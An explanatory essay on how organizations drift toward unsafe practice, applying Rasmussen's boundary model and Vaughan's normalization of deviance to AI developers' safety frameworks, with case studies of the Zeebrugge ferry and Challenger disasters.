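# Drift toward the boundary of safe performance in AI development and deployment

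## What drift means and how AI systems reach the public

In safety research, drift is an organization's gradual movement toward an accident through many small changes in how people work, none of them intended to reduce safety. For example, a plant might lengthen the interval between inspections by a week, then some months later let one engineer sign off where two used to. Each change has a reason, usually to save time or money, and after each one the plant seems to run as well as before.

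The idea of drift grew out of studies of accidents at sea, in spaceflight and in the armed forces. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, described how pressure to reduce cost and effort pushes work toward the limit of safe performance. The sociologist Diane Vaughan wrote of the normalization of deviance, in which an organization comes to accept a warning sign it once treated as a problem. Scott Snook, who studied a military accident, called the slow separation of daily work from written procedure "practical drift." Researchers have only recently applied these ideas to AI companies. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) make what they believe is the first sustained attempt to apply Vaughan's idea to the developers of the most capable models.

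In Rasmussen's account, the boundary of safe performance is the limit beyond which nobody can rely on an organization's way of working to prevent an accident or recover from one. The margin is the distance between that boundary and how the organization works today. Neither is easy to see from inside the organization. A plant that has used up nine tenths of its margin may have the same accident record as one that has used up none, so a clean record is weak evidence of how much margin is left.

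### Drift, a bad decision and a knowing violation

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019. According to Barkett and colleagues, Boeing had responded to a new Airbus model by fitting larger engines to an old airframe instead of designing a new aircraft. The engines changed how the plane handled, and Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when the plane pitched up too steeply. MCAS began as a minor system for rare situations. During development, Boeing gave it more control over the plane and made it depend on a single sensor, and each change was assessed as acceptable. On both flights, the software acted on faulty sensor data, and the pilots could not override it in time.

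In a case of drift, an investigator can't point to a single decision as the cause of an accident, as they could if a manager had waived a safety check that night. No single step stands out because people compare each one with the step before it and lose sight of the original design.

Normalization of deviance also differs from knowingly breaking rules for profit. Sociologists use the term "amoral calculator" for a decision-maker who weighs the cost of a violation against the gain and goes ahead if it is profitable. Normalization of deviance can happen among competent, sincere people who believe their work is safe. Fines and new rules may stop a calculator, but they do much less to change the behavior of people who think they are already complying.

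Drift and calculation are hard to tell apart in real cases. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) describes how Boeing, driven by competition, decided to bypass certain checks on the 737 MAX, and Barkett and colleagues themselves write that Boeing's engineers knew the risks. A company that skips a check it knows it needs, to save money, is calculating. Commercial pressure is present in both drift and calculation, so finding it does little to distinguish them. The difference is in what people believed when they decided, which outsiders rarely learn until an inquiry or a lawsuit brings out the internal messages.

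### The model and what surrounds it

Much technical research on AI safety concerns the model, the trained program that produces the answers or actions. Model-level alignment is work to make the model pursue intended goals and behave well. A safeguard is any measure around a model that prevents or limits harm, such as a filter, a limit on access or a person who checks the output. Companies do not always distinguish the two. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists a model's own "value alignment" among possible safeguards, along with human oversight and restricted permissions. The narrower sense of "safeguard", which excludes alignment, is more useful for questions about organizations because a company can remove a filter in an afternoon without changing the model.

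Dobbe, drawing on the engineer Nancy Leveson, argues that safety belongs to the whole system, including operators, managers and regulators, and that nobody can secure it through the model's design alone. One of his examples is a self-driving car Uber was testing, which killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The test driver, who was there to take over when needed, was looking at her phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board named her conduct as the probable cause, but it also faulted Uber for poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its drivers and a lack of measures against complacency. A better vision system or a working human check might have saved the pedestrian. The case supports Dobbe's point about systems, but it is not clear evidence of drift, because the findings he quotes don't show whether Uber's oversight had loosened over time or was poor from the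 start.

### From training to the release decision

Large AI developers now set out much of the release process in a safety framework, a published policy on which model capabilities require which safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* traces how such frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. The second version of OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company had begun to replace it, so its details may change. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls its framework the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and version 3.4 took effect in July.

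A developer first trains a model on a very large body of text, then improves it by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good results on tasks. Safety checks used to come mostly at the end of this work, but they are moving earlier. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI wrote that developers of the most advanced models should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run. The full version of this documentation would be an evidence-based argument about risk, like those used in aviation, which OpenAI called an aspiration. Employees also use a model before the public does, so OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages.

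An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. OpenAI runs automated evaluations on every model that the framework covers, with scores set in advance that indicate when a model may have reached a dangerous level of capability. It validates the results with slower "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or attacks by human experts. Testers use a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, with the best available tools, to approximate what a determined attacker could extract. The framework has two levels. A "High" capability significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A "Critical" capability opens a new route to such harm. High requires safeguards before release, and Critical also requires them during development. In *Path to Astra*,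 from September 2026, OpenAI placed a model at the Critical level for the first time, for its ability to find and exploit unknown security flaws.

The scheme's fixed thresholds guard against the drift that could come from judging each model only by comparison with the last. But OpenAI ordinarily asks for no further safety measures when it fine-tunes or compresses a model that fell below High, unless it has reason to suspect a significant gain in capability. The company says it relies on automated tests because it now releases models more often. That is a sensible adaptation, but it could reduce the safety margin if the deep dives became rarer.

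SiliconANGLE (2025) described OpenAI's head of preparedness as responsible for threat models, capability evaluations and risk thresholds. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company had broken up the preparedness team and given its work to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and told The Next Web that research leaders for each area of risk report to its head of safety (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026).

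Outside testing is evaluation by people who do not work for the developer, such as staff at a specialist firm or a government institute. It is largely voluntary. OpenAI promises independent evaluation of a model's capabilities if it judges that a release warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". Consulting outside experts is equally optional under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document that OpenAI (2026) published in May to cover its legal duties in California and the European Union. Anthropic must obtain an external review of its risk assessment when a model could automate or greatly speed up AI research and the public version of the assessment omits information that an outside researcher would need. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company alongside the board, can also request a review. In other cases, Anthropic describes external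 review as a practice it is working toward. Either company could therefore do less outside testing from one model to the next without breaking a rule.

At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders reviews the test results and safeguards plan and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the decision and can do so without the group. The leadership also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair. A board committee can demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide together and then inform the board and the trust. The board and the trust must explicitly approve the decision only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers' systems pose anyway. At both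 companies, someone responsible for revenue takes part in the final safety decision. Barkett and colleagues consider this the weak point and want the power to halt a release to be held outside the management chain that is under pressure to ship.

The developer publishes a system card with the release, describing how it tested the new model and what it found. A system card covers one model at one moment, so it is poorly suited to detecting drift. Anthropic's Risk Reports, which the company has promised to publish every three to six months, are better suited because they must list noteworthy cases in which its protective measures changed or departed from those in the previous report.

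### After release

A developer can open a model to a small group and widen access in stages. OpenAI lists this as an optional safeguard. How much a staged rollout protects depends on whether the next stage opens by default. Barkett and colleagues argue that if it opens unless someone proves harm, the burden of proof falls on whoever urges caution. They would open each stage only when there is positive evidence of safety.

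The next step is monitoring. In a February update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) assigned its platform safety teams to monitor how people use its models and how the models behave, and to act against violations. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, by November 2026 the company monitored most internal and external uses. Employees, users, regulators and the press can also report problems, which response teams investigate. OpenAI reconsiders its legally required report on each of its most capable models every six months, but considers an update unnecessary if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. If a company releases models frequently, that exception could apply often, even though people still use the older model.

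Rollback means withdrawing a version and restoring the one before it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has no criterion for when the company must roll back a released model. It commits OpenAI to reviewing its safeguards if there is reasonable evidence that they are failing, and leaves final decisions to the company's leadership.

Many models then pass to a deployer. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* uses the word only for organizations that serve models or AI-based applications to end users. In the wider sense that matters for drift, a deployer is any company or person who uses a model in a product or in their own work, including a programmer who lets an AI agent edit code. A deployer seldom has anything like a safety advisory group. A product or engineering manager typically chooses the model, decides which data and tools it can access, and specifies which actions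 need a person's approval. The employee using the model decides how carefully to read before approving. Dobbe notes that operators in every kind of system depart from the designers' procedures for rational reasons, sometimes to save time and sometimes because they know the work better. A departure therefore doesn't prove there is danger, and the developer, who wrote the instructions, may never hear of it.

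### The claim and four questions

The claim examined here is that safety can fall while every released model passes its tests, because the practices around the models weaken. For example, suppose one new model in twenty has a serious fault, and a month of testing catches nine in ten of these faults. About one released model in 200 then has a fault. If the company cuts testing to a week and catches only six in ten, the figure rises to about one in 50. Four times as many faulty models reach the public, even though new models are no worse than before and every released one passed its tests.

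Barkett and colleagues go further, arguing that the organizations building AI are predisposed to drift and can complete every safety process and still fail. Their evidence does not support claims this strong, as they partly concede. They chose three famous disasters, which can illustrate how drift works but not how often it ends in an accident. They find conditions consistent with drift at AI companies, but write that "consistency is not proof". They also grant that AI developers know far more about these dangers than NASA or Boeing did at a comparable stage, though they doubt that awareness is enough.

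Four questions put the claim to the test in any particular episode.

1. What was the limit, written or understood? It may be a threshold in a safety framework or a length of testing that staff took for granted. Without an earlier limit there is nothing to measure movement against.

2. What pressure acted on it? Competition is the obvious candidate, but safeguards also have a running cost. The monitoring that OpenAI made mandatory for its most capable training runs in 2026 adds roughly 20 percent to the computing they need, as Constantin reported.

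3. Did practice change in steps, each judged against the one before? A single leap points to a bad decision. Steps alone do not prove drift, since a company may loosen a rule because it has learned that the rule did no good. Barkett and colleagues suggest looking at the timing: revisions that follow new safety findings look like learning, and revisions that follow competitive events look like normalization.

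4. What warning existed, and whom did it reach? If the people who decided understood the warning and went ahead for the money, the episode is closer to calculation. If they had come to regard it as normal, or never received it, drift is the better explanation. Anthropic undertakes to show its unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees, and OpenAI lets staff request a summary of test results. Both measures add to the number of people who know about a problem without adding to the number who can stop a release.

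## The Zeebrugge ferry and Rasmussen's model of migration toward the boundary

The British car ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized on March 6, 1987, minutes after it left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge for Dover. It had sailed with its bow doors open, and the sea flooded the vehicle deck. The UK government's summary, *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise* (2015), gives the death toll as 193, five more than the formal investigation had confirmed by September 1987.

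The crew member responsible for closing the doors was asleep in his cabin. An inquiry could stop there, and many do. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, observed that accident reviews often attribute 70 to 80 percent of cases to human error. He thought such findings explain little, because the departures from procedure that Dobbe described are normal in any job. People usually write a rule with one task in mind, but the worker who has to follow it is handling several at once. Civil servants can even strike by following every rule. After an accident, an investigator can therefore easily find someone who broke a rule, often by doing what everyone there normally did.

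### How separate decisions combined

Rasmussen drew a tree of the decisions that led to the ferry's capsizing. They came from six areas: vessel design, harbor design, cargo management, passenger management, traffic scheduling and vessel operation.

Some of the decisions made the ship less stable. The shipyard added equipment that made the ship heavier. Truck companies routinely overloaded their vehicles, and the ferry company sometimes carried too many passengers.

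Other decisions changed how the crew docked and left port. Managers transferred the Herald to Zeebrugge, where the berth differed from the one at Calais. At the highest tides the Zeebrugge ramp could not reach the upper vehicle deck, so the crew lowered the ship by pumping water into tanks at the bow, and some of that water was still aboard when the ship sailed. Managers also put the crew under time pressure. Captains and crews adjusted their routines and came to rely on shortcuts, some of them unsafe. The captain that evening assumed the doors were closed because nobody had told him otherwise.

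According to Rasmussen, the decision makers were all trying to make their own part of the operation cost-effective. None of them could see the whole operation in their daily work, and some, such as the truck companies, did not work for the ferry operator. But captains in the fleet had noticed part of the danger and asked for a light on the bridge to show whether the doors were closed, and managers turned them down.

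Rasmussen cited court reports on Zeebrugge, on the chemical plant disasters at Bhopal and Flixborough, and on Chernobyl as evidence that organizations migrate toward accidents under competitive pressure. The Zeebrugge tree alone is weaker evidence because it has no dates. It shows how the decisions combined, but not that work on the ferry became steadily less safe. Chernobyl is a poor example of competitive pressure because the Soviet state ran the plant and had no competitors. Production targets may put as much pressure on people as a market does, but then the pressure is broader than competition.

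The same pressure reached the organizations that were supposed to check the shipowners. Rasmussen made another map from accidents involving supertankers and car ferries. He found that competition in the depressed shipping market of the 1980s neutralized insurers and national authorities. Shipowners gained influence over the classification societies, which set technical standards for ships and certify them, and the two groups together left legislators poorly informed. Rasmussen and Svedung (2000), in *Proactive Risk Management in a Dynamic Society*, raised similar concerns about competition and deregulation in aviation and nuclear power.

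### Three boundaries and two gradients

To explain the pattern, Rasmussen pictured all the ways an organization could do its work as a space with three boundaries. Beyond the boundary of economic failure, the organization cannot cover its costs. Beyond the boundary of unacceptable workload, people cannot or will not keep up. Rasmussen called the third the boundary of functionally acceptable performance, which is the same as the boundary of safe performance. *Going Solid* (Cook and Rasmussen, 2005), which applied the model to hospitals, called the organization's current position in this space its operating point.

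Rules and goals leave people many choices about how to work, and two gradients influence those choices. Managers press for lower costs, which moves the operating point away from economic failure. Staff look for ways to do the job with less effort, which moves it away from an unacceptable workload. Both gradients lead toward the boundary of safe performance. An organization also gets frequent information about its costs and workload, but very little about how close it is to that boundary.

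People move toward the boundary unevenly, because conditions change from day to day and they keep trying slightly different ways of working. Rasmussen compared this variation to Brownian motion, the random jitter of molecules in a gas. The comparison leaves out that people remember what worked. An officer on a late ferry might go up to the bridge a few minutes before the doors close and find that the ship leaves on time. If nothing goes wrong, he may do it again on a day when the ship is not late. In this way, random trials can add up to steady movement in one direction.

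A counter-gradient pushes people away from the boundary. Rasmussen's example is a "safety culture" campaign, which encourages people to stop well short of the real boundary. His diagram therefore has a second line inside the first, the perceived boundary of acceptable performance, and he labeled the gap between them the error margin. People can respond only to the boundary they perceive, and as Cook and Rasmussen pointed out, only an accident shows clearly where the real one lies.

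This gap can close without anyone knowingly taking a risk. Suppose the real boundary is at 10, and a company sets a limit of 6. Staff always work right up to the limit. After every year without an accident, managers conclude that the limit was too cautious and raise it by 0.5. The company reaches the real boundary after eight years, although nobody has exceeded the limit in force.

The model has been influential. *Transgressing the boundaries* (2021), a post on the blog Surfing Complexity, names Nancy Leveson, David Woods and Sidney Dekker (who later wrote of "drift into failure") among the researchers whose work reflects it. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* classes both it and Leveson's model as "systemic", meaning that they explain accidents by interactions across a whole system of people and technology.

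### Why layered defenses decay unseen

Hazardous systems usually have several defenses against the same accident, so that one can fail without disaster. Engineers call this defense in depth. Rasmussen saw a problem with it. Someone who neglects one defense while the others hold saves time or money immediately and sees no ill effect.

Suppose a ferry company makes 1,000 sailings a year, and on ten of them a crew member forgets the doors. Three people check the doors one after another, and each misses one error in ten. A ship then leaves with open doors about once in 100 years. If the first person stops checking to save time, the rate rises to once in ten years, and there is still a 60 percent chance that no ship will leave with open doors in the next five years. If the second person then stops too, trusting the other two, the rate rises to once a year. The second person's decision saved the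 same few minutes as the first's but added ten times as much risk.

Rasmussen wrote that the boundary of safe behavior for one person depends on whether other people have breached their own defenses. A practice that was safe last year can become unsafe because of a change in another department. He expected defenses to degenerate systematically wherever pressure to save money dominates, until an ordinary variation in someone's behavior is enough to trigger an accident.

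He also argued that if a safety measure had prevented the error that set off an accident, another error would very likely have set it off later. This is plausible when many errors can lead to the same disaster. It is less convincing for Zeebrugge, where a light on the bridge could have warned the crew that the doors were open, however they had been forgotten and whatever else had gone wrong in the company. A good final check can make up for a lot of decay in earlier ones, as long as it stays reliable.

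Decay is also easier to detect in the defenses than in the accident record. In the ferry example, the third person normally finds the doors open once in ten years. After the first person stops checking, this happens about once a year. A company that logged what each check caught would have a good chance of noticing the change before a ship sailed with its doors open. Rasmussen described a similar principle in nuclear power, where major accidents are too rare for anyone to measure their frequency. Designers therefore assume that operators will verify the failure rate of each defense separately while the plant is running.

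### A worked example of drift and compensation

Rasmussen's paper has no equations, but a simple calculation shows how its parts fit together. The numbers here are illustrative, and nobody has measured them at a real company. Suppose a company starts with a margin of 10 units. Each quarter, pressure to save cost and effort moves it 0.5 units toward the boundary, and counter-pressure moves it 0.3 units back. The net drift is 0.2 units a quarter. Random variation also moves the company back and forth, but it averages out to zero. The mean time until the company crosses the boundary is therefore the margin divided by the net drift:

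mean time = margin ÷ (pressure − counter-pressure) = 10 ÷ (0.5 − 0.3) = 50 quarters

If pressure doubles to 1.0 and nothing else changes, net drift rises from 0.2 to 0.7 and the mean time falls to about 14 quarters. The mean time falls by much more than half because the counter-pressure had been canceling most of the original pressure but cancels little of the increase.

Now suppose the company buys better equipment, which widens the margin to 15. If drift stayed at 0.2, the mean time would rise to 75 quarters. But managers use the extra room to work faster, which raises net drift to 0.3. The mean time is then 15 ÷ 0.3, or 50 quarters, as before. Using an added safety margin to gain speed or cut costs is called compensation.

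An average leaves out random variation, so the last column of the table gives the chance that the company crosses the boundary within five years. The variation is assumed to have a standard deviation of one unit a quarter.

| Situation | Margin | Net drift per quarter | Mean time to crossing | Chance of crossing within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 0.2 | 50 quarters | 14% |
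| Pressure doubles | 10 | 0.7 | About 14 quarters | 86% |
| Wider margin with compensation | 15 | 0.3 | 50 quarters | 3% |

The wider margin still cut the chance of an early accident from 14 percent to 3 percent, because random variation alone is less likely to carry the company across a wider gap. The faster drift used up this advantage over the following years. Managers who judged the new equipment by its first five years would think it a success, and might feel justified in going even faster.

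Rasmussen's evidence for compensation comes mostly from road traffic. He cited studies that found it after anti-lock brakes and separate bicycle paths were introduced. One explanation, Gerald Wilde's theory of "risk homeostasis", is that people adjust their behavior to keep the risk they perceive steady. Rasmussen doubted that drivers respond to anything as abstract as risk. He thought they respond to how the car handles, and speed up until they sense they are close to losing control.

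If people always work near the point of losing control, their safety depends on whether they can recover once they pass it. A safety improvement can therefore make things worse. Rasmussen warned that a redesign may leave less room for recovery or make the loss of control more sudden. Suppose new brakes let a driver take a bend faster before the car begins to slide, but leave less time to correct the slide. A driver who compensates by speeding up to the new limit is worse off than before. An AI company would be compensating in the same way if it responded to a better-behaved model by cutting its tests.

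Studies of drivers do not show that risk compensation is complete everywhere, or how strong it is in organizations. Managers cannot sense their safety margin as directly as drivers sense the road. They may miss an improvement in safety and so not take more risk in response, or they may overestimate it and add more risk than it removed.

### The simulation

In the calculation above, the pressure is constant and the boundary stays still. *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem*, presented at a system dynamics conference in 2017, gives a more elaborate version of Rasmussen's model. System dynamics simulates how quantities that affect one another build up or run down over time. For example, a long run without accidents can lead a company to cut its safety budget, which later makes accidents more likely.

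The simulation models a safety system under pressure to improve performance. The forces Rasmussen described cause the boundary of acceptable performance itself to drift, as with the company that kept raising its limit. This drift can push the organization into what the paper calls "flirting with the margin", where the risk of a catastrophic failure is very high. In various scenarios, the simulation reproduced the behavior that Rasmussen and other researchers had described.

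The simulation is a useful check on Rasmussen's logic. Writing a verbal theory as equations can expose gaps that nobody had noticed, and the simulation shows that the forces Rasmussen named are enough to produce drift. It is not evidence that those forces caused the accident at Zeebrugge or anywhere else, because the modelers started from the account they were trying to reproduce.

The paper also used simulation experiments to look for ways to improve safety. If pressure can shift the limit that people accept, staying within that limit gives little protection. The organization has to base the limit on something pressure cannot easily change, such as the angle at which a ship capsizes.

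### Rasmussen's remedies

Rasmussen expected a wider safety margin to help less than hoped, because people would adapt to it. He had more confidence in safety campaigns, which had helped industry reach a high level of safety, but a campaign works only while it continues. The worked example supports this. If the company raised its counter-pressure from 0.3 to 0.7 and kept it there, it would on average move away from the boundary and have only about a 2 percent chance of ever crossing it. In practice, the cost of this effort would eventually push the company toward economic failure, and managers would look for savings. Once the counter-pressure fell back to 0.3, drift toward the boundary would resume.

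Rasmussen thought the most promising approach was to identify the boundaries of safe operation explicitly, make them visible to the people doing the work, and let those people practice coping near them. He argued that an organization that knows where the boundary is can work fairly close to it, which costs less than keeping a very large margin. This may also be safer, since large margins tend to erode under pressure in ways that nobody can predict. When people forget what a wide margin is for, it looks like waste, and someone will eventually try to cut it.

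Rasmussen had less faith in detailed rules set by regulators, who typically needed six to ten years to develop adequate ones. By then the technology had changed. He noted a shift in the United States toward general duties, such as the duty to provide a workplace free of recognized hazards, which leave each company to work out the details. But companies may work them out in their own favor. He acknowledged that the public worried such laws were too loose, and that governments usually responded by requiring companies to document how they complied.

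Rasmussen and Svedung developed the idea into what they called proactive risk management. An organization sets an explicit target for safety, measures its actual level, and corrects the difference before an accident happens. Like a thermostat, this fails if the measurement is wrong. Rasmussen had written in 1997 that "no control system will perform better than its measuring channel." He wanted investigators to ask whether each decision maker, from the regulator down to the operator, has a safety goal they can act on, knows the current state of the defenses, is competent to respond, and will put safety first when it costs money.

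Both works also favor making safety part of ordinary management. Rasmussen argued that a separate safety department becomes obsolete once safety is one of the targets every manager has to meet. OpenAI's reported decision to hand its preparedness team's work to existing teams follows the same pattern. Barkett and colleagues would move in the other direction, by creating an independent power to halt releases. Rasmussen was concerned with knowledge, since the people closest to the work understand it best, whereas Barkett and colleagues are concerned with the pressure to ship. A company could meet both concerns by having its managers measure the safety margin and giving someone else the authority to stop them. Rasmussen's account of the shipping industry supports giving someone else that authority, but it also warns that outside checkers can come under commercial pressure.

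Finding the boundary is the harder problem. Where accidents are small and frequent, as on building sites, a company can track safety by counting injuries. For rarer accidents, such as plane crashes and hotel fires, industries have learned mainly by studying the latest disaster. Neither method works for an accident so severe that society will not accept even one, so nuclear plants rely on predictive analysis of how their defenses could fail. Rasmussen thought such analysis could locate the boundary for a power station or a chemical plant, where the hazards are well defined and the equipment is stable. For less structured work, he called it "still a research issue".

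AI development is closer to the less structured kind. The capability thresholds in OpenAI's framework make one type of boundary explicit, but they cover only what a model can do. They don't specify how short a test can become, or how many people can stop checking, before the organization can no longer rely on the result.

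## The Challenger launch and Vaughan's normalization of deviance

In Rasmussen's model, an organization drifts partly because it gets little information about how close the boundary is. The engineers who worked on the space shuttle's booster rockets had plenty of it. They found damaged seals on flight after flight, measured the damage and wrote reports about it. Diane Vaughan developed the idea of normalization of deviance to explain why the flights continued anyway.

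The shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing the seven people aboard. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986) traced the loss to a joint between the two lower segments of the right booster, where the seals failed and let hot gas escape.

### What the O-rings did

Each booster was a stack of steel segments filled with solid fuel. Two rubber O-rings sealed the joint between each pair of segments, and putty shielded them from the heat. At ignition, pressure inside the booster pushed the first ring into the gap to seal it, and the second ring was a backup. The boosters' manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the work, expected hot gas never to touch either ring.

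Thiokol had calculated that pressure would squeeze the joint shut, but a 1977 test showed that the metal parts bent away from each other and widened the gap. The second ring might then no longer touch the metal, so it worked as a backup only if the first ring failed early. In August 1985 Thiokol estimated that the second ring would seal during the first 0.17 seconds after ignition, was less likely to seal between then and 0.33 seconds, and had only a slight chance of sealing after that.

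Marshall stopped classifying the second ring as a dependable backup in December 1982. Shuttle rules required systems like this one to survive a single failure, so NASA approved a waiver, or formal exception, in March 1983. NASA now officially recognized that a leak past the first ring could destroy the shuttle, but the commission found that managers still believed the second ring would work in all but the worst cases.

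### The damage from 1981 to 1986

The table shows the main findings from the commission's flight records. Field joints, one of which failed on Challenger, connected the booster's segments. Nozzle joints connected the booster to its exhaust nozzle.

| Flight | Joint temperature | What inspectors found | Official response |
|---|---|---|---|
| STS-2, November 1981 | 70°F | First ring in a field joint eroded by 0.053 inch | No review for the next flight considered it |
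| 41-B, February 1984 | 57°F | Erosion in a field joint and a nozzle joint | Acceptable, because the predicted worst case was less than a ring had survived in a test |
| 51-C, January 1985 | 53°F | Gas got past the first ring in two field joints, and heat reached a second ring for the first time | "Acceptable risk", because exposure was brief and there was a second ring |
| 51-B, April 1985 | 75°F | First ring in a nozzle joint lost 0.171 inch and never sealed; second ring lost 0.032 inch | A formal launch constraint, which the booster manager waived for every later flight |
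| 61-A, October 1985 | 75°F | Gas got past the first ring in two field joints; erosion in a nozzle joint | Headquarters' review for the next flight did not mention it |
| 61-C, January 12, 1986 | 58°F | Erosion in a field joint and a nozzle joint | Headquarters' review for Challenger did not mention O-rings |

Challenger's joint was at 31°F when it launched.

Inspectors found damage or signs of heat in these joints after two of the first nine flights and after 12 of the next 15. Part of the increase came from a change in how the joints were tested. After assembling a joint, workers pumped in air to check it for leaks, and NASA raised the pressure of this check in stages, from 50 to 200 pounds per square inch. The higher pressure was better at exposing a bad seal, but it also blew holes in the putty, which directed narrow jets of hot gas at the ring. The share of flights with nozzle damage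 rose from 12 percent to 88 percent as the pressure increased. Engineers and managers knew about this side effect but kept the higher pressure because they wanted to be sure each ring could seal. The choice was defensible, but it gave them a familiar explanation for damage that might otherwise have alarmed them.

### How the standard moved

*The Challenger Launch Decision* (Vaughan, 2015; first published in 1996) reconstructs nearly a decade of decisions about the boosters. Vaughan found a five-step cycle that NASA and Thiokol repeated from launch to launch, as in the decision to fly mission 41-C after the damage on 41-B.

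1. A signal of danger appeared. Inspectors found a charred patch about an inch long on the first ring of a field joint.

2. An official act acknowledged the danger. Thiokol filed a problem report, and Marshall began to track the damage.

3. Engineers reviewed the evidence. Thiokol calculated that hot gas could remove at most 0.090 inch from a ring. In a laboratory test, a ring with 0.095 inch missing had still held.

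4. An official act accepted the risk. Marshall recorded that the damage was no constraint on future launches, and NASA headquarters approved the next flight, accepting that some erosion might occur.

5. The shuttle flew. Mission 41-C returned safely in April 1984, with new erosion in a nozzle joint.

The original design allowed for no erosion, so every damaged ring was evidence that the joint did not work as intended. After 41-B, reviewers asked whether the damage was less than a ring could survive, and after more safe returns, whether it resembled damage they had already accepted. When headquarters reviewed the damage from 51-C in February 1985, the chart that listed the risk as acceptable cited the 41-C review as its authority. No one ever decided to replace the design requirement with a weaker one. Erosion eventually dropped out of NASA's system for tracking anomalies because, according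 to testimony by the shuttle program's manager, Arnold Aldrich, the booster project did not consider it an anomaly.

The margin also appeared to grow, although nobody had improved the joint. In 1984 the predicted worst-case erosion was 0.090 inch and the tested limit was 0.095, a margin of about 5 percent. Later tests showed that a ring could seal with 0.125 inch missing. After the accident, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, defended his description of the margin as wide by noting that this new limit was more than twice 0.053 inch, the worst erosion seen in a field joint. The higher limit was a real finding, but much of the apparent gain came from comparing the limit with the worst erosion seen so far instead of the worst predicted.

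The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, called this way of deciding "a kind of Russian roulette", in which NASA lowered its standards because it had got away with it last time. Vaughan's *Theorizing disaster* (2004) rejected the comparison because the engineers relied on analysis as well as past success. They did do real analysis, but they kept relying on it after a result that should have made them doubt it. The nozzle-joint ring on flight 51-B eroded by almost twice the predicted maximum. Marshall concluded that this ring had never been able to seal and that a leak check at too low a pressure had missed the fault. The astronaut Sally Ride, another member, suggested to Mulloy that if the prediction was wrong for the nozzle joint, the similar prediction for field joints was suspect too. He replied that the field joints already had the stronger leak check. His answer addressed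 that fault but not the possibility that Thiokol did not understand how the seals failed.

### Vaughan's three elements

The first element in Vaughan's explanation of why the cycle continued even as the damage got worse is what she calls the production of culture. The people working on the boosters built up a shared belief that the risk was acceptable, and each acceptance became a precedent for the next. Engineers helped form this belief rather than having managers impose it on them. Those who opposed the Challenger launch had written the risk assessments that justified earlier launches. One of them, Roger Boisjoly of Thiokol, told the commission that test results had made him comfortable with flying under normal conditions.

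Vaughan uses the term "culture of production" for the wider pressures that made this belief seem reasonable. Congress and the White House had cut NASA's budget at the start of the shuttle program, and the agency sped up its launch schedule to secure continued funding. Engineers already expected to trade safety against cost and time because of their training and earlier jobs. A booster manager told her that he spent far more time on parachutes than on O-rings. If the parachutes failed, the boosters sank and NASA lost expensive hardware, whereas eroded rings had no serious economic consequences. This is an example of Rasmussen's imbalance of information.

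Structural secrecy, the third element, means that the division of labor and the reporting lines kept people who might have stopped the flights from seeing how serious the problem was, without anyone having to hide it. Before each launch, a review passed up through four levels of management. According to Vaughan, engineers at the bottom level argued over thick packages of charts for a day, but by the top level the review had shrunk to two pages and ten minutes. Warnings could be lost in this shortening. The commission's records show that after flight 51-C, Marshall received an 18-page analysis which warned that cold made it more likely that gas would get past the first ring, but headquarters saw only one page, which didn't mention temperature. Outside safety inspectors heard about a problem only if NASA's engineers considered it serious.

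Thiokol and Marshall did give headquarters a detailed history of the erosion in August 1985, and the commission later judged that this history was enough to require a fix before the next flight. But the presenters also concluded that it was safe to keep flying. Senior officials received the facts together with the booster team's interpretation of them, so better reporting alone might not have changed the decision.

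### The night before the launch

The commission and the press gave a different explanation, that managers under pressure to launch on time knowingly risked people's lives. The best evidence for it comes from a teleconference on January 27, 1986, between Thiokol's staff in Utah and NASA's managers in Alabama and Florida.

The forecast for the next morning's launch was about 26°F. Boisjoly argued that cold rubber would close the gap slowly, so if the first ring failed, it might fail too late for the second to help. He compared pushing a cold ring into the gap to shoving a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack. Thiokol had also tested how well the rubber sprang back when the metal moved away from it. At 100°F the rubber stayed in contact, at 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact when the test ended after ten minutes. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president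 of engineering, recommended against launching below 53°F, the lowest joint temperature on any earlier flight.

George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch and NASA might have to wait until April to satisfy it. Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. According to Boisjoly, he and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, the senior executive present, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the final decision, and Thiokol recommended the launch.

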